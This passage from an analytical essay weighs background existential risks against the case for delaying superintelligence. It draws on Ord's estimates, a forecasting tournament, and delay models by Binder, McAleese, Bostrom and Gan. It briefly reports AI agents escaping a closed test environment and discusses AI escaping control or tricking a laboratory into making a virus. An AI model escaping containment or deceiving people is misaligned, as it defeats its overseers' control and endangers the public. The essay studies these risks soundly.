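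AI work would continue after the war began. Most of the stock of computing power is outside Taiwan, and because the stock has been growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, about 70% of it is less than a year old at any time. Those chips could run for years, so American and Chinese developers could keep training models and improving algorithms unless their governments took the chips for military work, which seems likely in a long war. Models that plan operations, find targets or break into enemy networks would then be among the last to lose their computing power.

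The same war would raise the risk of nuclear use, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. In *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing and the players on the Chinese side feared for their government's survival. A game cannot measure the probability of nuclear use, but it shows how a conventional war could lead to it. Even if the fighting stayed conventional, the two countries whose agreement matters most for controlling nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI would be enemies for years afterwards.

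Estimates based on the average length and average hazard rate of stalls will understate the danger if the worst stalls are also the longest, as they may be. Suppose an unchosen stall is equally likely to be a five-year plateau with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year or a fifteen-year aftermath of war with a rate of 0.5% a year. The risk is about 0.5% in the first case and 7.2% in the second, which averages 3.9%. Using the average length of ten years and the average rate of 0.3% gives only 3.0%.

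Most of the extra risk in the second case comes from the war and would exist even if AI development continued. The dangers of a post-war decade are therefore poor evidence against a moratorium agreed in peacetime. Like a plateau, such a moratorium would not carry the extra risk from war, unless enforcing it damaged relations between the great powers.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and the time needed to rebuild

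A larger catastrophe could stop AI development almost completely. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on optics from Zeiss in Germany. Chipmakers buy many of their specialised chemicals from Japan. A nuclear war between Russia and NATO could destroy several parts of this supply chain within hours, along with power grids, ports and many of the people who know how to run the factories. A nuclear war in South Asia would leave the factories standing, but smoke from burning cities could cut harvests around the world, and governments trying to feed people would have little money or electricity for training AI.

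Smaller shocks have done less damage than many people feared. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian firms supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers use in their lasers. Both stopped production, but chipmakers relied on stocks and other suppliers. Covid-19 helped cause a chip shortage that closed car factories, but AI researchers kept working from home, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. A pandemic would have to be far deadlier to stall AI, perhaps deadly enough that technicians, lorry drivers and power-station staff refused to go to work. Such a pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact, so recovery could be faster than after a nuclear war that killed as many people.

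Some societies have recovered from catastrophes, but none of those catastrophes was a worldwide industrial collapse. In "Bones, Bombs, and Break Points" (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most bombed Japanese cities returned to their earlier rank by size within about 15 years. The United States, which was undamaged, helped them recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. The population took well over a century to recover, though Europeans kept their main technologies.

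Writers on collapse mostly expect survivors to rebuild eventually. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, and that the knowledge and materials left behind would give survivors a head start. Luisa Rodriguez, in a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it very unlikely that even the loss of most of humanity and its infrastructure would lead directly to extinction. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but he worries that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal. Industry might then have to restart on charcoal and water power, which the science writer Lewis Dartnell considers possible but difficult.

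None of this gives a reliable date for the return of advanced AI. If several industrial regions survived, a few decades would be a plausible guess, because they could rebuild chip factories from existing designs. If industry collapsed everywhere, the delay could last for centuries. Surviving data centres could run existing models wherever there was electricity, and some people could get useful advice on medicine or farming from smaller models on their own computers. But without factories to replace failed chips and power supplies, little of this AI would still work after a few decades.

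The survivors could be in more danger than people are today. Some nuclear weapons would probably remain, with weaker governments to guard them and fewer working agreements to restrain their use. A second disaster would also be more likely to kill everyone if the population were already smaller and hungrier. Some risks might fall for a time, since a society without modern laboratories could not engineer a pandemic. The memory of the first catastrophe might also make people more careful, as the Second World War led governments to found the United Nations. But once people had rebuilt modern industry, they would again face the risks of engineered pathogens and of building superintelligence. The long delay might have made them little safer, because alignment research would probably have stopped when the laboratories did, and some of its findings would be lost.

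## How large the other risks are once AI is set aside

Published estimates of existential risk from causes other than AI range from less than 1% to about 15% per century. All rely heavily on judgement, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. The two most useful sets, from Toby Ord and a 2022 forecasting tournament, differ by roughly a factor of ten.

### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of about a dozen dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years to 2120. Each estimate is his rounded judgement after reviewing the evidence. For nuclear war, he started from a 5% chance of a full-scale war during the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's prospects, which gives 0.1%. For AI, he put the chance that something more intelligent than humanity would be developed at 50%, and the chance that people would then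 lose control of their future at 20%, which gives 10%. Aird (2020) gathered these figures and many older ones in a public database.

If the yearly hazard rate h is constant, the chance of getting through a century without an existential catastrophe is e^(−100h). If the chance of catastrophe over the century is p, then h = −ln(1 − p)/100. The table applies this formula to Ord's estimates, and the last column gives each risk's share of the total hazard excluding AI.

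| Danger | Chance in 100 years (Ord) | Yearly hazard | Share without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 37% |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 37% |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.020% | 22% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
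| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to affect the total.

Ord put the total risk, including AI, at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them (5/6) equals the chance of surviving AI (9/10) multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. The chance of surviving the rest is therefore 0.926, which leaves a risk of about 7.4% a century, or 0.077% a year. Subtracting 1 in 10 from 1 in 6 gives 6.7%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the futures where AI causes a catastrophe but another danger would have caused one later if AI had not.

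Combining the non-AI rows directly gives a somewhat higher figure, 8.7% a century or 0.091% a year. The two figures differ because of rounding. All the rows together, including AI, give 17.8%, which Ord would round to 1 in 6. Twenty years of waiting would carry an existential risk of 1.5% to 1.8%, depending on the figure used, and people would have faced some of that risk without the delay.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI estimates were wrong by that much in the same direction, the risk over twenty years could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 5.3%. His figures also assume that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce these dangers. Without that effort, he would put the total closer to 1 in 3.

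Other researchers disagree with Ord by far more than a factor of three. Aird's database includes an estimate by James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, who put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over a century at 0.0002%, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure. Fodor asked readers not to take his number very seriously. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that difference cannot explain much of the gap.

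Estimates for natural dangers are the best supported, because people have a long record of surviving them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used this reasoning in 2019 to conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. No such record exists for engineered pathogens, and the record for nuclear weapons covers about eighty years.

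### What has changed since 2020

Ord's figures partly reflect when he made them. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. They put superintelligent AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology at 5% each, an engineered pandemic at 2% and nuclear wars at 1%. Taking AI out of their total leaves almost 15%. In 2020, Ord put nanotechnology and several other dangers at 2% combined, and he ranked AI far higher.

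In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes made extreme warming less likely, and most of the existential risk had come from that possibility. But the IPCC also now expects severe effects at lower temperatures than it once did, which partly offsets these improvements.

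Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the New START treaty was due to lapse two years later, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.

He saw both good and bad developments in pandemic risk. Scientists developed several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, though most experts had expected it to take at least two. But governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories continued research that made pathogens more dangerous. He also thought language models would help more people acquire the skills to build a biological weapon.

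Ord did not update his estimates because he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. This is reasonable, but it means his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war could stay the same even if the real danger changed a lot. If the nuclear risk had doubled since 2020, the total risk without AI would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### The forecasting tournament

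The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests on short-term questions, and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say.

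The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the table, the medians for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The totals come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

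| Cause, by 2100 | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The specialists in each row work on that row's danger, except in the bottom row, which covers specialists of all kinds. About 30 people answered as AI specialists, 13 as nuclear specialists and only 7 as specialists in biological risk. The institute put the pathogen questions in a separate survey, with no discussion, because it feared that a written argument about how to kill everyone with a pathogen might help somebody do it.

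Taking AI out of the superforecasters' total leaves an extinction risk of about 0.6% by 2100, or 0.008% a year. That is a tenth of the rate implied by Ord's table, and over twenty years of waiting it would add up to less than 0.2%. The specialists' figures leave about 3%, or 0.04% a year. These subtractions are rough because the institute asked about the total separately, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%, so most of their remaining 0.6% has no named cause.

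Part of the difference from Ord is that his figures include permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. The superforecasters put the non-AI risk of catastrophe, defined as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, at about 0.09% a year. That happens to match the rate from Ord's table, but Ord would usually expect people to recover from such a catastrophe.

The participants argued for months, but few changed their minds. Their estimates of different risks were also strongly correlated, so people who rated AI as very dangerous tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens too. An argument about delay that uses the AI specialists' estimate for AI and the superforecasters' estimates for other risks therefore combines the views of two groups that disagree about both. Anyone who adopts the specialists' 3% for AI should at least consider their higher figures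 for the other risks, which make waiting look more dangerous as well.

The results so far do not show whether to believe the superforecasters or the specialists. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published its findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters who did well on the short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks than other forecasters did. The superforecasters' errors about AI benchmarks are a reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate for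 AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust their estimate for nuclear war.

There are also reasons to doubt the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about extinction for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The form of a question can also greatly affect the answer. In the institute's survey of the public, people who gave odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has measured by how much.

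A newer panel run by the same institute partly separates AI from other dangers. For many of the questions in its May–June 2026 survey, forecasters considered specific scenarios for AI progress, which helps to isolate the risk that rapid progress adds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters now think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050. This category covers much more than extinction, so the new forecast does not replace the 2022 figures.

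### Would nuclear war become the main threat?

Ord's estimates imply that if governments stopped AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers would each pose more than thirty times as much existential risk as nuclear war, which would make up about 1% of the remaining risk. Ord found no established way in which an all-out nuclear war with existing arsenals would kill everyone, though he noted in 2024 that the arsenals were likely to grow.

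The assumption holds up well for global catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and five times as likely as engineered pathogens. With AI set aside, nuclear weapons account for more than half of the catastrophic risk they estimated.

The superforecasters' figures in the two sets of columns imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, much like Ord's 2% for a full-scale war. The nuclear specialists' figures imply about 7%. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' figures imply about 1% and the biological specialists' figures 33%. These two groups' estimates of the chance that someone will cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen are within a factor of four of each other. They disagree much more about whether the pathogen would reach the last isolated groups of people,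 and that judgement largely decides whether pathogens or nuclear weapons are the larger risk once AI is set aside. Seven specialists answering one survey without discussion are not enough to settle the question.

Some estimates would rank nuclear war first even for existential risk. One is a 2018 model in Aird's database by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. In it, the danger of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-run potential by about 0.29% a year, roughly three times the entire non-AI hazard in Ord's table. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%, still more than Ord's rate for engineered pandemics. Both models count lasting damage to civilisation as well as extinction. Denkenberger based his estimate of that damage on a survey sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself.

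"Dominant" can mean that a risk makes up most of the total or that it has grown, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In Ord's table, engineered pandemics make up 17% of the yearly hazard with AI included and 37% without it, but their own hazard is 0.034% a year in both cases.

The distinction between a danger's share of the total risk and its absolute size matters most for people who think AI is extremely dangerous. *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats nuclear war and bioterrorism as real threats but says that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. On that view, a successful ban would cut the total risk enormously, and nuclear war and pathogens would go from a very small share of it to nearly all of it. That would be a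 reason to spend more on those dangers after the ban, but not a reason to oppose it.

The absolute risk would rise only if the period of exposure were longer, weapons became more dangerous, or the world lost protection that AI would have provided. The tournament forecasts suggest slightly that the yearly danger may grow. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear extinction were 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, which imply a yearly rate after 2050 about ten times the rate before 2030. The yearly rate implied by their forecasts for nuclear catastrophe hardly changes. Perhaps they expected future wars to be deadlier, though numbers this small may also reflect careless rounding. If they were right, assuming a constant rate overstates the danger of a delay in the next two decades and understates the danger of one lasting until the end of the century.

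Nuclear war is only part of the danger from war. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. That is 17 times his estimate for nuclear war itself. A great-power war could also lead governments to build biological weapons, abandon safeguards on new technology or race to deploy AI. Ord's estimates for individual risks already include these effects, so adding the 1.7 points to his total would count them twice.

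### Climate change and technologies nobody has listed

Climate change has a similar indirect effect. Ord put its direct existential risk at 0.1% over the century, but guessed that removing the problem would cut total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, because countries would quarrel less and could spend their effort on other dangers. A ten-year delay to AI would change these figures little unless advanced AI would have cut emissions quickly or made carbon removal much cheaper. Most of the warming in the next decade or two will come from past emissions and existing energy systems.

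"Unforeseen" dangers and "other" human-caused ones together make up nearly 60% of the non-AI hazard in Ord's table, and their estimates have the least evidence behind them. The "other" group includes nanotechnology, permanent dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments. Few people listing such dangers in 1930 would have included nuclear weapons, so it is reasonable to allow for unforeseen ones, but this doesn't show whether the allowance should be 3% or 0.3%. If the estimates for both groups were ten times too high, the non-AI hazard would fall from 0.091% to about 0.042% a year, and engineered pandemics would make up four-fifths of it.

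The risks in these rows may also depend on AI. Unforeseen technologies have to be invented, and AI is doing a growing share of scientific research. A moratorium that slowed research in general would postpone some of these dangers along with superintelligence, so keeping the full 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers after removing AI probably overstates the remaining risk. Plan A would have vast numbers of expert-level AIs, so the same dangers could arrive sooner under it than Ord expected.

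### When AI is part of another danger

Subtracting the AI row assumes that each catastrophe belongs to only one row, but many would belong to more than one. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's participants described how AI might cause extinction, they named biological and nuclear weapons among the means. If an AI system designed a virus and tricked a laboratory into making it, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pathogens. Williams suggests that the biological specialists may have been thinking of such cases, because their high figures for extinction don't fit well with their modest forecasts for laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks.

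Suppose a quarter of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics depends on AI systems more capable than any that exist when a moratorium begins. An effective moratorium would then lower the figure from 3.3% to 2.5% a century. If another quarter depends on people misusing models that are already available, the moratorium would not remove that part. MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing models in use, and nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on thousands of private computers. These models may even become more dangerous over time, as users learn more about what they can do and laboratory equipment gets cheaper. The institute's later study of how much AI raises the chance of a human-caused epidemic is a better guide to the overlap between AI and pandemic risk than subtracting from Ord's estimate.

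The conversion formula also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it assumes a hundred years of exposure. Ord thought there was an even chance of superintelligence before 2120, and he expected it to help with other dangers if it went well. Suppose that, if it came before 2120, it would arrive on average halfway through the century and then end either the other dangers or humanity. People would be exposed to the non-AI risks for only about 75 years on average, so a century risk of 7.4% would imply a yearly rate of about 0.10%, not 0.077%. Estimating the risk of a delay requires the yearly rate in years without superintelligence, which none of these estimates was designed to measure.

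## How the danger of waiting is calculated

Several researchers have built simple models that estimate the best length of delay by weighing how fast waiting makes AI safer against how fast background risk accumulates. Their estimates range from a few months to several decades, mostly because they count different deaths and make different guesses about progress in AI safety.

### The best length of delay

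In 2021 the researcher Damon Binder published one of the simplest of these models. He assumed that people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose, that a safe one would end every other existential risk, and that an unsafe one would kill everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of building a safe one.

Let h be the hazard rate of existential catastrophe from everything except AI. If h is constant, the chance of surviving to year t is e^(−ht). Let p(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year t is safe. Humanity has to survive until the launch and the launch has to go well, so the overall chance of success is

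P(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t).

This changes at a rate of e^(−ht) × (p′ − hp) per year, where p′ is the yearly increase in p. Waiting therefore helps for as long as

p′/p > h.

Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and another year of research would raise that by 1.6 percentage points. The relative gain, p′/p, is then 1.6/80, or 2% a year, so waiting is worthwhile unless background risk is above 2% a year.

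To find a launch date, Binder assumed that AI risk falls exponentially, from r₀ today to r₀e^(−λt) after t years. If r is the risk at a given moment, then p = 1 − r and p′ = λr, so waiting helps while λr/(1 − r) is greater than h. Solving for r gives the risk at which to launch and the time needed to reach it:

r* = h/(h + λ), t* = (1/λ) × ln(r₀/r*).

If AI risk is already below r*, the best choice is to launch at once.

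In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, so people should launch advanced AI when AI risk reaches about 1%. If AI risk starts at 20%, this means waiting about 30 years, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. If background risk is 1% a year, people should launch when AI risk reaches about 9%, after about 8 years, and the chance of success is 84%. Waiting 30 years at that level of background risk would lower the chance of success to 73%, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

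The table gives the results for other rates of safety progress, starting from an AI risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (λ) | Launch at, if h = 0.1% | Wait | Launch at, if h = 1% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 50% | None |
| 5% | 2.0% | 46 years | 17% | 4 years |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 2.0% | 5 years |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate. Fast progress shortens it because researchers finish sooner, and very slow progress can shorten it because each year of waiting achieves too little to justify the background risk.

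Binder's background risk of 0.1% a year is close to the rates implied by Ord's estimates. The superforecasters' figures imply about 0.008%, which would lengthen the wait in the third row to 55 years. But the later years of waiting add little. At a background risk of 0.1%, the first ten years raise the chance of success from 80% to 92%, and the next twenty add only four percentage points. Any wait between 20 and 40 years gives a chance of success within one point of the highest possible. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to delay for the next few years than for picking a date decades away.

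h should also exclude any background risk that a safe superintelligence would not remove. If it would remove only half the risk, h in this example should be 0.05%, and the wait becomes 37 years.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a similar comparison but assumed that AI risk falls linearly rather than exponentially. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point a year. He concluded that delay reduces total risk as long as background risk is less than about 1% a year.

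Binder's condition gives a slightly different break-even rate for the same guesses. Raising a 50% chance of success by one percentage point is a relative gain of 2%, so waiting would at first be worthwhile even with a background risk of nearly 2% a year. The break-even rate then falls to 1% as AI becomes safe. It starts above 1% because a catastrophe during the delay changes the outcome only if AI would have gone well, which at first has a 50% chance.

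Both rates are far above most estimates of background risk. Using Ord's figures, McAleese put the combined existential risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and natural disasters at 0.003% a year. He thought humanity could wait a thousand years if those were the only dangers. He put the risk from new technologies such as engineered pathogens and nanotechnology at about 8% a century, which is a yearly average of less than a tenth of his break-even rate.

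McAleese treated the dangers from new technologies as transition risks, for which an average yearly rate can mislead. If nanotechnology arrives in 2040 with a one-off risk of 2% that a safe superintelligence would prevent, postponing superintelligence from 2035 to 2045 adds that 2%. A further delay to 2055 adds no more risk from nanotechnology, because people will already have faced it. So the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the length of the delay. McAleese favored slowing the other dangerous technologies too, which would allow more time for alignment without exposing people to those technologies first.

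### Counting the deaths of people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays because he counts years of life for existing people. He begins by comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years of remaining life. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, the average is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

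The 97% limit depends heavily on how many years success is assumed to add to the average life. Bostrom finds that the limit would be 33% if success added only 20 years. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, so it does not show that anyone should accept a 97% risk that a few years of work could reduce.

His next model includes that option. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. If AI risk falls exponentially, as in Binder's model, the launch that maximises expected years of life comes when AI risk reaches

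r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

Because m₁ is tiny, this formula is almost the same as Binder's, with ordinary death in place of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's m₀ is 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is 25 times Binder's background risk. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom gets a best wait of 8.1 months, compared with 30 years in Binder's example.

Bostrom's short delays are mainly due to old age and disease, so they are not evidence that nuclear war or pandemics make waiting dangerous. Adding an extinction risk of 0.1% a year to his death rate shortens the delay from about eight months to about four. Catastrophes that people would survive matter even less. A 0.1% yearly chance of a war that killed a quarter of humanity would add 0.025 percentage points to a death rate of 2.5%.

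The 1-in-40 rate also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives the right average lifespan, but it assumes that people die at the same rate at every age, when most of the deaths lie decades ahead. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Putting that rate into his formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be a little shorter, because the people now alive would be growing older, but still many times longer than eight months.

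His more detailed models let the rate of safety progress vary. Before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can study only its weaker predecessors, so he assumes moderate progress. After they have that system but before they release it, he expects a burst of progress. In one scenario, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. These models also discount the future by 3% a year, assume that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

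If the system starts with a 20% or 50% risk, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, the length of the two fast phases. At 80%, it is 6.3 years. Bostrom therefore favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before release. In many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development before the pause. When he adds safety tests, the best plan becomes a rule for responding to their results instead of a fixed date.

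Bostrom also considers what happens if the world becomes more dangerous while people wait, for instance through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war. He models this by doubling the annual death rate from 2.5% to 5%. The best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a 20% starting risk, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for an 80% risk. For a 50% risk, it stays at 1.3 years. He calls the effect fairly modest, but the added 2.5% would mean about 200 million more deaths a year, far more than in any year of the Second World War.

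If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it, so a longer pause could be justified. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate before launch falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is about five years for a 20% risk and about 15 years for a 50% risk. A moratorium that left medical AI legal might therefore do less harm to people now alive, if that AI could slow ageing.

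Most critics have attacked what Bostrom counts. In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that years of life do not capture those wishes. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this way of counting as the whole of ethics, and wanted to work out what one part of a more complex view implies. He also argued that governments mostly put their present citizens first.

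The objections limit the use of the arithmetic but do not change it. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people a launch would kill. One reader observed that killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then pass Bostrom's first test. Hardly anyone would accept that, including people who care only about those now alive.

### Pausing early or late

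The launch of a superintelligence may be a gradual process rather than a single event. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month period that begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that, if developers move at full speed, this period carries a 75% chance of people permanently losing control of AI. Part of that risk comes from each month that an AI of a given ability is in use. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger AI and, in his main model, depends on how far developers advance, not how fast.

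Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

He first considers the case in which safety research achieves nothing and the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because people live for another year with the first model, which is not very dangerous. When development resumes, the company has four times as much computing power and passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the risk from 75% to about 70%. A later pause leaves people living with a more dangerous model, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

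An early pause lowers the risk in this case, but a steady slowdown raises it because the company spends longer at every level of danger. Gan finds that limits on research computing like those the AI Futures Project has proposed would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

Pauses look much better if safety research works. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose that figure so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a strict safety regime. The 40% is therefore an assumption of the model, not evidence that pausing works. If the company also switched its research computing to safety work during the pause, the risk would fall to about 15%.

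Gan's hazard covers only loss of control of AI, so the background risk has to be added. A year of background risk adds 0.001 to cumulative hazard at an annual rate of 0.1%, or 0.01 at 1%. Both are small beside the net saving of 0.173, even in the case where safety research achieves nothing. Counting a full year also overstates the delay, because the company catches up after the pause and finishes only about five months late.

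The comparison is closer for people who think AI is less dangerous. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the whole calculation would scale down in proportion, and the pause would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.6 percentage points. A background risk of 0.1% a year would still be too small to cancel that reduction. A background risk of 1% a year would cancel about two-thirds of it over five months and exceed it over a full year.

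Bostrom prefers a late pause, while in Gan's main scenario an early one is better. Bostrom imagines a finished system that developers can study fairly safely under controlled conditions. Gan assumes that the latest AI is already in use and could escape control at any time. Whether to pause early or late thus depends on how well companies can contain an unreleased model. OpenAI's July incident, in which agents escaped a closed test environment, is a reason to doubt that they can do so reliably. Gan also tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves to month 9.2.

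### Compute overhang

Chip production could continue during a pause in AI development. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 11 times as large after a two-year pause. The danger of this compute overhang is that developers could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended, and progress that would have taken years might take months. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way.

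McAleese gives several reasons to expect that an overhang would make AI more dangerous. When hardware is cheap, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence. A small laboratory may have no safety team, and inspectors may not know that it exists. Having more developers also worsens competition and makes agreement harder. Bostrom adds that people would miss the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

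Gan's calculation partly answers this objection, because in his scenario without safety progress, the computing power that accumulates during a pause lowers the risk. But this holds only if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly could add to the risk. Such a rise seems likely, because the people who test each model and respond to its failures do not work faster when more chips are available.

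Binder's formula can account for an overhang with a lower rate of safety progress, λ. Suppose research would cut AI risk by 10% a year, but the growing overhang offsets half of that, so λ is 5%. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait lengthens from 30 years to 46, and the chance of success drops from 96% to 94%. At a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait shortens from eight years to four. If the overhang cancels all the progress, waiting only adds danger. Tom Davidson's proposal to stop building data centres during a slowdown would avoid much of this problem.

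### When the assumptions fail

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces AI risk, and the models use very different guesses. Binder's example has AI risk falling by 10% a year. Gan assumes it falls by 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year, and at that rate Binder's 30-year wait would be about five years. In Gan's model, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no regulatory policy can both keep each company's risk below about 1.6% a month and delay progress by no more than a year.

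If safety research makes no progress, λ is zero and Binder's threshold rises to 100%. The best choice is then to launch at once, however dangerous the AI, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. This conclusion holds only if background risk must stay above zero forever, which people dispute. A government would also do better to find out why the research had stalled than to launch or just wait.

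Background risk may also change during the delay. The condition for waiting still compares p′/p with h, using the value of h in the year in question. If a background risk of 0.1% doubled every decade, perhaps because pathogens became easier to make, the best wait in Binder's example would fall from 30 years to about 18. If governments halved the risk every decade, it would rise to nearly a century. Reducing nuclear and biological risk would therefore make a long delay safer and make it worthwhile to wait longer.

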